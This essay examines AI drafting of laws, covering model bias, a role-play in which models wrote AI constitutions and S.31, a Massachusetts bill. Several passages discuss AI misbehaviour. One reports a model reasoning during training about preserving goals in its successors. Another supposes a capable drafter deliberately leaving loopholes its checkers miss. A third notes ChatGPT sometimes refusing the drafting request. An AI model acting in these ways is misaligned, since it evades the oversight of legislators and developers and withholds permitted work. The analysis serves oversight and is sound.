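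Neither document is binding law, but each affects a model's behaviour more directly than a statute can. A bias in today's model could also pass into the document and from there into the next model, a feedback loop that ordinary legislation lacks. Suppose staff remove half of any bias at each revision. If training reproduces the rest exactly, an eighth of the original bias remains after three revisions. If training doubles the rest, each new model is as biased as the last. Nobody has published figures for how much bias staff remove or how strongly training reproduces what remains.

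The model is still worth involving because it can point out instructions that contradict each other or that it would misread, problems that the people who wrote them may overlook. Having the model comment seems much safer than having it write the first draft, because the staff still choose the words.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

McQue points out that the companies behind AI tools are themselves subject to regulation and very interested in how legislators write it. The worry can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

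1. Small choices of wording change what a law does.
2. A model may lean towards its maker, towards AI systems in general or towards goals of its own.
3. The people who review its draft may miss the lean.
4. So the regulated party helps to shape its own restraint.

The argument holds even if nobody plans the slant, which could come from training data that nobody at the company chose with legislation in mind.

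The first premise is well supported. *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, Schneier on Security) describes a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Privacy campaigners liked the bill, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. The article also cites the political scientist Amy McKay, who studied 564 Senate committee amendments to the Affordable Care Act and the positions of 866 lobbying groups. She found that some lobbyists' comments directly became amendments, and that donations to particular senators raised an amendment's chance of passing.

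Sanders and Schneier explain how AI could automate this. A language model would write many small amendments and predict which ones a reader would dismiss as unimportant. A second system would estimate how much money each would make for a client, and a third would work out which legislators to approach and how. In 2023 they called the full system hypothetical, though they thought existing tools could already tackle each step. People would still have to supply the campaign money and the personal contacts.

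A drafter could weaken a law by changing the wording of its compute threshold. Suppose a developer uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pre-train a model and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ in post-training. A law that covers models "trained" with more than 10²⁶ FLOP applies to it, because the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. If the drafter writes "pre-trained" instead, the model is exempt. A legislator who did not know the difference could easily mistake the change for a technical refinement.

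### Do models lean?

The second premise has much less direct evidence behind it, and the evidence differs for each kind of lean.

Nobody seems to have published a test in which several companies' models drafted the same AI law and researchers checked whether each draft favoured the model's own maker. A company could produce such a bias. Hersey notes that OpenAI's systems can already detect political questions, so the company could in principle tailor the answers. All the legislators Hersey interviewed for the article used ChatGPT. But this is not evidence that any company has slanted a draft, and one caught doing so would lose customers and invite harsher laws.

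Priestley, the Vermont legislator, told McQue that she wonders whether a model will admit its own weaknesses. When she asked one about the harms of AI, she was surprised that it gave her data showing AI was risky. Her experience is slight evidence against a crude bias but tells us little about a subtle one, since a model can describe the dangers of AI accurately and still write a weak definition.

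There is better evidence that models prefer text written by AI. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models gave their own writing higher marks than other writing that people judged equally good. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own work. In *AI–AI Bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2025), models chose between products, academic papers and films from descriptions, some written by people and some by language models. The models tended to pick the items that a language model had described.

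Both experiments used models that are now old, and a preference for AI-written text is different from a bias toward protecting AI companies. The results matter most if a legislature uses a model to compare drafts or sort public comments, because a lobbyist who wrote with AI might have an advantage over a citizen who did not.

The most relevant finding about models' own goals comes from an October 2026 Apollo Research report on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

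This matters most for the third proposal. A model that thinks about how training will affect its successors has an unusually direct way to influence them if it helps write the document its developer trains them on. But Apollo saw the behaviour only occasionally, in one model, and during training rather than legal drafting, and the goals appeared to be the developer's. The finding makes the premise more plausible for future systems, but it is not evidence that any model has slanted a rule.

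### Forty constitutions for an imaginary AI nation

Ricaud and Galushko ran the only large experiment on what models write when the subject is AI. In April 2026 they told models that AI agents had been given a virtual world to live in and needed a constitution. They asked for rights, protections for vulnerable groups, mutual obligations and "red lines that cannot be crossed". People could enter this world in only half of the 40 sessions.

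In each session, one model played a neutral secretary, who kept the record, and five delegates with fixed outlooks, such as a libertarian, a communitarian or a digital rights expert. Half the sessions added an authoritarian delegate who had access to texts on authoritarian constitutions. The delegates wrote proposals separately, reacted to the pooled proposals without knowing who had written each one, and then made final arguments. The secretary turned the debate into a constitution, and the delegates voted on each clause.

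Enslaving an AI's mind was a red line in all 40 sessions, and 38 included clauses on ending an agent's existence. The table shows what else each model family emphasised.

| Model | Developer | What its constitutions emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | Protecting an agent's existence; red lines |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | Freedom of thought and expression (half of all clauses) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | Red lines; more clauses about humans than any other family |
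| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral AI | Non-discrimination, control of data, fair procedure |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | No strong emphasis |
| Elephant Alpha | Undisclosed | No strong emphasis |

The results for the GLM and Elephant models are less certain because each ran only four sessions, while the others ran eight. Sorting clauses by theme was also partly a matter of judgement. When two of the researchers independently sorted 100 clauses, they agreed on 64.

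Only 33 of the 627 clauses (about 5 per cent) mentioned humans, and Gemini and Mistral wrote 27 of those. Even when people could enter the virtual world, 11 of the 20 constitutions had no provisions about them.

The treatment of self-modification is more worrying for anyone who wants AI to draft safety law. Of the 49 clauses about an agent changing itself, 41 granted a right to do so, four restricted it and none banned it. A GPT-OSS constitution let agents modify their "learning objectives, and value-alignment parameters", and a Mistral one let them evolve their own goals and values. The constitutions treated all this as a kind of learning, and none distinguished between an agent that learns from experience and one that rewrites its own objectives. A real law on self-improving AI would have to start with that distinction.

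Only 18 of the 86 clauses on ending an agent's existence named anyone with the power to do it. Many clauses required due process without creating a court or tribunal to provide it. Human constitutions offer plenty of examples to copy, so a lack of precedent can't explain these omissions. The format may be part of the reason, because the secretary had to compress each debate into a few short articles.

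The arbitrary speaking order also influenced the text. The digital rights expert always spoke first, because its computer file came first in alphabetical order, and it supplied 36 per cent of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a delegate. Most of the others supplied about 15 per cent each, though their arguments were just as good. The authoritarian delegate, by contrast, had no measurable effect on the themes of the constitutions. It voted for every clause in the Mistral and Elephant sessions and against 94 per cent of the clauses in the GLM sessions.

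This role-play does not show that the models want freedom from human control. The researchers asked for a bill of rights for AI agents in a fictional nation, and a human novelist given the same instructions might have written something similar. The researchers did not ask for rights for people, so the models' omission of them is weak evidence of hostility to people. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and none was drafting a law for a human legislature.

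But the experiment shows that models from competing companies can miss the same point, as all six did with self-modification. It also shows that they tend to leave out protections for people against AI unless asked, so a legislature that wants those protections should include them in its instructions. Ricaud and Galushko regard the method as an aid to human drafters, not a replacement for them.

### Would reviewers notice?

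Costa Rica provides the best evidence for the third premise. Everyone involved knew that ChatGPT had written the bill, and critics had already complained of invented facts. The committee nevertheless kept a definition that, taken literally, shifts responsibility from companies to software. The reviewers missed a fairly visible mistake, and a deliberate slant would presumably be harder to see. But the bill has not become law, and in mid-2025 it was still awaiting a report from the Assembly's legal staff, who may yet correct it.

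The chance of missing something grows with the number of slanted clauses. Suppose a bill has ten and reviewers notice each with a probability of 90 per cent. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

On the other hand, the reviewers would almost certainly catch at least one of the ten slanted clauses, and a suspicious pattern might make them reread everything. A single slanted clause has only a 10 per cent chance of getting past them, but if it does, there is no pattern to alert them, and one well-placed exemption may be all a developer needs.

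The argument's conclusion is therefore plausible but unproven. Wording matters and reviewers do miss things, but nobody has shown that a current model systematically favours its maker when it drafts law. This justifies caution, particularly where a developer's own model drafts the rules that bind it, but not keeping AI out of drafting altogether.

### What the replies cover

Defenders of AI drafting have three main replies. They work well for ordinary legislation and less well for the other proposals.

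| Reply | Text for a legislature | Treaty language | A maker's own document | Updates without a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry lobbyists already draft law | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| People can inspect and repeat a model's draft | Yes | Yes | Only if the company publishes enough | Only if they do it before the change takes effect |
| Humans still enact the law | Yes | Yes | Company staff approve it, not a legislature | No |

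The reply about lobbyists is fair. Sanders and Schneier write that nearly 90 per cent of the US federal lobbying industry serves corporate interests, so the realistic alternative to an AI draft is often a company's draft. Treaty negotiators also know how to deal with biased drafts, because every government brings one.

However, legislators know who pays a lobbyist. Kolodin called ChatGPT his "subject matter expert", a term people use for an adviser they consider neutral. A popular model can also influence far more laws than a lobbyist can. KJZZ reports that the United States has more than 7,500 state legislators and that they often have to draft their own bills. If many of them asked the same model to define a frontier developer, one bad definition could end up in dozens of states.

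The strongest of the three replies is that a model can be inspected. A legislator can have it write the same clause a hundred times and see what it would write for a different client, neither of which she could do with a lobbyist. She can also change the name of the company in the prompt and see whether the draft becomes stricter. To find a bias that one model always shows, she has to compare it with other models, and that fails if they all share the bias.

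Reproducing a draft also requires the exact prompt and the same version of the model. The sponsors of Costa Rica's bill published their prompt, but OpenAI has since replaced the version of GPT-4 that ChatGPT used in May 2023, so outsiders can't easily check how typical its answer was. Outsiders can read the final text of a document like Claude's constitution, but they would need the earlier drafts to see which sentences the model wrote and what the staff changed.

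The third reply is that an AI draft has no legal force until people adopt it. A statute needs a vote, and a treaty usually needs a signature and then ratification, so there are at least two chances to stop a bad clause. This protection depends on how carefully people read the draft, and Arizona's governor could not have given the AI-written definition extra scrutiny because she didn't know it was there. With a company's training document, the people who approve the text work for the regulated party, and voters have no say.

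Human enactment gives no protection under the fourth proposal, because a legislature that lets an AI revise a rule is agreeing in advance to changes that nobody has seen. Some laws already change without a new vote, such as American income tax brackets, which rise with inflation every year, but they follow a fixed formula that anyone can check. An AI system that decided whether a new algorithm justified a lower compute threshold would be making a judgement. The system could keep up with research better than a legislature can, but if it ran on a commercial model, the model's developer could change the law by releasing a new version.

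## How an AI-drafted rule could be checked before it binds

A legislature that drafts laws with AI needs a way to find mistakes before the laws take effect. An early Massachusetts bill is a good test case because it is short, regulates AI and credits ChatGPT.

Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold used ChatGPT to help draft bill S.31, which he filed in January 2023, about seven weeks after the chatbot came out. Li, in *State Senator drafts legislation to regulate tools like ChatGPT*, quotes his spokesperson as saying that he used it to "illustrate its power" and that it got the bill about 70 per cent of the way. Governing's *Lawmakers Experiment With ChatGPT to Write Bills* reports that ChatGPT sometimes refused the request or stopped halfway, and could not format a Massachusetts statute entirely correctly. The bill was a demonstration with an early model, so it is poor evidence of how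 well a 2026 model would draft, but a check would still have to find faults of this kind.

### Bill S.31

The Massachusetts General Court's *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023) covers any company "operating" a large-scale generative model, meaning a machine learning model with at least one billion parameters (roughly, weights) that generates text or other output. The company must watermark the model's text or offer another way to identify it, protect the data of people whose information the model was trained on, and keep the model from being used to discriminate. It must also get consent before using personal data, delete or anonymise data it no longer needs, and regularly assess and reduce risks.

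Each company must register with the attorney general within 90 days of the law's effective date and describe its model, including the training data and intended use. The attorney general can write regulations and sue violators under section 4 of chapter 93A, the state's consumer protection law. A disclaimer at the end attributes any errors to the bill's "human authors", not the language model.

S.31 never became law. In December 2023 a committee merged it with twelve other bills into the Massachusetts General Court's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2023). That bill left a new board to regulate data security, consent and deletion, which three of S.31's duties had covered. The merged bill died at the end of 2024, according to BillTrack50 (2023). Two legislators refiled it as the Massachusetts General Court's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*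 (2025), which was still before the Senate's budget committee on 12 November 2026, eighteen months after it arrived there.

### Four test cases

Suppose the legislature had passed S.31 as written. The table applies it to four invented companies.

| Test case | Result under S.31 | Might a human drafter have left the same gap? |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up runs a recipe chatbot with two billion parameters | Registration and all six duties apply | Yes, any size threshold covers some harmless models |
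| A new company trains a model that could help design a pathogen, and has released nothing | Probably no duty applies yet | Yes, the EU's AI Act exempts research before release |
| A developer uses a powerful model only inside the company | It may have to register, but perhaps not assess the model's risks | Yes, most AI laws concentrate on released models |
| A developer with $50 billion in revenue ignores the law | Up to $5,000 per violation, if the penalty applies at all | Yes, other bills borrow the same penalty |

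The threshold was already low in 2023, since OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. "Other forms of output" might even cover a large weather model, but a model with 900 million parameters that specialised in designing viruses would be exempt.

The second and third results depend on the word "operating", which S.31 does not define. In the ordinary sense of the word, a company still training its first model is not operating it. An established developer's risk assessments, however, must cover the "design, development and implementation" of its products. OpenAI would therefore have had to assess its next model during training, while a newcomer would not, and neither would have had to stop training.

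S.31 arguably reaches internal use, because a company operates a model even if only its own staff use it. But the risk assessments cover "products and services", and an internal model may be neither. Registration is also due within 90 days of the law taking effect, and the bill sets no deadline for a model that starts running a year later. Finegold's later bill, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (Massachusetts General Court, 2025), covers internal use more clearly. It would require large developers to send the attorney general summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

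The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 4* sets the penalty at up to $5,000 per violation, which the imaginary developer earns in about three seconds. The total depends on how a court counts violations, and S.31 gives no rule for counting them. Failing to register might be one violation, while leaving the watermark off a million texts might be a million, with a total penalty of up to $5 billion.

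S.31 also has a less visible fault. Section 4 penalises conduct that violates "section two" of chapter 93A, the general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, but the bill never says that breaking its own rules violates section two. A company's lawyers could therefore argue that no penalty applies, and the attorney general would answer that legislators obviously meant to include one. The more serious threat is that a court could also order the company to comply. Defying that order would cost it up to $10,000 per violation and could put it in contempt of court.

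Human drafters make similar mistakes. The merged bill of 2023 uses the same shortcut to section 4 in a part about armed robots. Finegold's 2025 bill raises the maximum penalty to $1 million, but it omits a section heading and has the secretary of elder affairs certify revenue for an AI fund, apparently a leftover from another text. The bill discloses no use of AI. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) recounts that the European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act did not mention generative AI because policymakers were not yet considering it. Most of the checks that S.31 needed would therefore be useful for any AI law, whoever drafts it.

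### Eight checks

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| People settle the policy before AI drafts | Choices the model would otherwise make, such as whether training counts | Questions nobody thinks to ask |
| Models from rival developers each write a draft | A clause that favours one developer | Mistakes the models share |
| Other models and human experts search for loopholes | The undefined "operating"; the missing link to section two | Loopholes that new technology opens later |
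| Fixed test cases with agreed answers | Gaps in scope, including those that amendments create | Cases nobody wrote down |
| Disclosure of prompts and edits | Which words came from the model | Secret use of AI |
| Legal review | Conflicts with other statutes; false citations | Bad policy in good legal form |
| Recorded vote | A text that legislators will not put their names to | Clauses they did not read |
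| Expiry date | Outdated thresholds; faults that appear only in practice | Harm before the date |

An AI-drafted rule is easier to check if legislators write down their policy decisions before they see the draft. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that people are less likely to rely too heavily on AI advice if they must make their own decision before seeing it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested. A legislator who begins with a finished draft may therefore come to want whatever it contains. S.31's purpose clause puts public safety first, yet five of its six duties concern discrimination, plagiarism or personal data. A page of policy decisions written beforehand would have exposed the mismatch.

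Legislators could write test cases alongside the rule, with the answer they want for each. If California's legislators had included a case where an AI agent escapes and hurts nobody, they would have seen that their definition of an incident left it out. Legislators could also rerun the tests after every amendment, as programmers do when they change software. If two good lawyers disagree about how the rule applies to a case, the wording is probably unclear.

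The search for loopholes is harder to judge, because a reviewer who reports none may have read carefully or hardly at all. A method in *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) could help. To test whether AI models can trace complex legal logic, lawyers created puzzles by making small, plausible changes to real statutes that stopped the law from working properly. In one case they altered definitions so that the duties in the rest of the law covered much less. Each puzzle took an expert 3 to 10 hours.

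A legislature could test its reviewers the same way. Suppose lawyers plant ten flaws in a draft, and the reviewers find eight of them along with twelve genuine ones. If genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the twelve are about 80 per cent of the total, so the draft had about 15 genuine flaws and about three remain. If the genuine flaws are subtler, that estimate is too low. Planting the flaws would take 30 to 100 hours, and someone would have to remove them afterwards.

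S.31 names ChatGPT in its title, which is more disclosure than most bills offer. But Finegold's office said only that the chatbot "defined a key term", expanded the operating standards and clarified registration. Readers can't tell who chose the figure of one billion. A useful record would include the prompts, the model version, its first output and every later edit, so that outsiders could repeat the work.

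Disclosing AI use can also hurt the person who discloses it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators gave identical texts lower marks when a label attributed them to AI, even if the label was false. A label may therefore make reviewers harsher without making them better at finding mistakes. Legislators who expect harsher reviews have a reason to hide their use of AI, and Bar-Siman-Tov warns of "shadow AI", undisclosed use by members and their staff.

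A text can pass official review with obvious faults, as a draft national AI policy did in South Africa. The cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026. A month later the communications minister withdrew it because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). BusinessDay reports that he thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. The faults came to light only after the government had published the draft for comment, which is a good argument for publication. But a false reference is among the easiest faults to find, since anyone can look it up, whereas finding the missing link to section two takes a lawyer who knows Massachusetts law.

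A recorded vote might make legislators read an AI-drafted rule more carefully, though the vote itself would not find errors. Bengio and colleagues note that over-reliance on automated output seems to vary with accountability. That is thin support, and a member who follows the party line has little reason to read the rule.

An expiry date suits an experiment better than a restraint on dangerous development, because a developer that disliked the limits could end them just by blocking their renewal. A compulsory review that leaves the old rule in force until legislators replace it seems safer. Finegold's 2025 bill comes close to this, since the attorney general would recommend new definitions every year.

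### Models that make the same mistakes

Asking several models to draft or review a law helps most when they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, from 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In another, from 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so models' errors may overlap more as models improve.

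*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a smaller comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models, is consistent with that finding. Four models failed the same six of 46 hard science questions, and they tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample was too small to rule out chance.

Taking the clause that most models prefer could make a draft worse. The best evidence from law is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent.

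The same results suggest a better way to use several models, which is to have a lawyer investigate every question on which they disagree. On all but five questions, at least one model was right, so the lawyer would have had a chance to correct nearly all the errors. But this would have been a lot of work, because some models were right and others wrong on 205 questions, two-thirds of the total. Leaving out the weakest models would reduce the work but hide some errors. Drafting also differs from a multiple-choice test, because two models can word a clause differently and both be right.

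### Reviewers who trust the text, and too few of them

Human reviewers have their own shared tendency to let AI mistakes through. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described by Bengio and colleagues, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that participants missed errors in chatbots' answers even though they knew the purpose of the experiment. It attributes this to people's trust in text that is fluent, long and human-sounding.

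Fluency is a poor guide to whether a legal answer is correct. When Manrique and colleagues asked models for written answers, the models that addressed the question most directly tended to be less correct, and only about half of the legal rules that models cited were the right ones. Newer models with access to legal databases would probably do better, but readers still couldn't judge correctness from style.

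Having the model justify each clause may not help reviewers catch its mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A link to the statute that a clause amends makes checking easy in this way, but a persuasive paragraph about why the clause is sensible does not. Reviewers also tend to miss problems that the system did not flag. This is a particular danger in a bill, because the worst fault may be a missing clause.

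Careful review takes more experts than most legislatures have, and the lawyers who draft for the US House are already overstretched. Manrique and colleagues had three specialists for the 1,042 questions in their full test. People edited 93 per cent of the questions at least once, yet one answer still read "thirty percent (10%)". In a statute, an error like that could change the size of a fine.

AI can also add to the work of reviewing a rule. Bar-Siman-Tov describes how opponents of a single bill in the Italian Senate submitted millions of amendments to delay it. Language models make that tactic easier. If a company's allies filed 10,000 different amendments to an AI law and a lawyer spent ten minutes on each, the review would take nearly 1,700 hours. Other models could sort the amendments and group the duplicates, and an Italian study he summarises concludes that they would be useful for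 this. The lawyers would then depend on a model to identify the amendments that mattered.

### A drafter more capable than its checkers

Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. A weak checker reviewing a strong drafter would object to good clauses and accept the errors it shared with the drafter. Officials who saw many false alarms might start ignoring the valid ones.

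None of those models was trying to hide anything. A capable AI drafter could deliberately leave a loophole that it expected its checkers to miss, and no experiment on legislation has tested whether they would find it.

One partial answer is to have people or a weaker model draft the rule and the strongest model check it. Another is to ask the checker narrow questions. It may be unable to tell whether a 300-page bill is sound, but it can work out whether the bill covers a company that trains a model and never releases it. Short laws are also easier to check. S.31 fits on four pages, so anyone can find its faults in an afternoon.

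### What parliaments have adopted

Bar-Siman-Tov describes the first international guidelines for AI in parliaments, which the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body, published in July 2024. Twenty-two experts produced the 40 guidelines, which cover topics from ethics and privacy to system design and user training. The guidelines emphasise accountability, transparency and human oversight. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the worldwide organisation of national parliaments, has also issued guidelines.

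Neither set is binding. Their principles support several of the eight checks, especially disclosure, but a parliament could have excellent rules for buying and supervising AI systems and still pass a clause that nobody had tried on a test case.

Few parliaments have got even that far. In the Union's 2024 survey of 115 parliaments and chambers, 3 per cent used AI to draft bills and manage amendments, and about 27 per cent planned to use it in lawmaking. Only 14 per cent had internal procedures on AI, and 7 per cent had comprehensive rules. The drafting figure may leave out shadow AI, since official replies do not cover members' private use of chatbots.

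### A sound text and a working law

All these checks are of a rule's wording, and a clearly worded duty may still be impossible to carry out. Andrew Sellars, a law professor at Boston University, told Li that he saw no technical solution for the watermarking that S.31 required. Engineers would have had to run a trial to find out whether one existed, since legal review could not settle that.

Better wording would not make violations easier to detect either. Suppose the checks had fixed every flaw in S.31, so that it covered training, defined "operating" and set a penalty of $1 billion. If the attorney general had a 5 per cent chance of discovering and proving an unregistered training run, the expected cost to the developer would be $50 million, and a company with more than that to gain would still expect to profit from breaking the law. S.31 creates a public register but no inspectors, so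 the attorney general would depend mostly on honest companies and informants.

Before a law takes effect, an agency could test whether it can detect unregistered training runs. It could ask a cooperative developer to start a large run without registering it, then measure how long the agency's officials take to notice. A cooperating developer would probably be easier to catch than one trying to hide.
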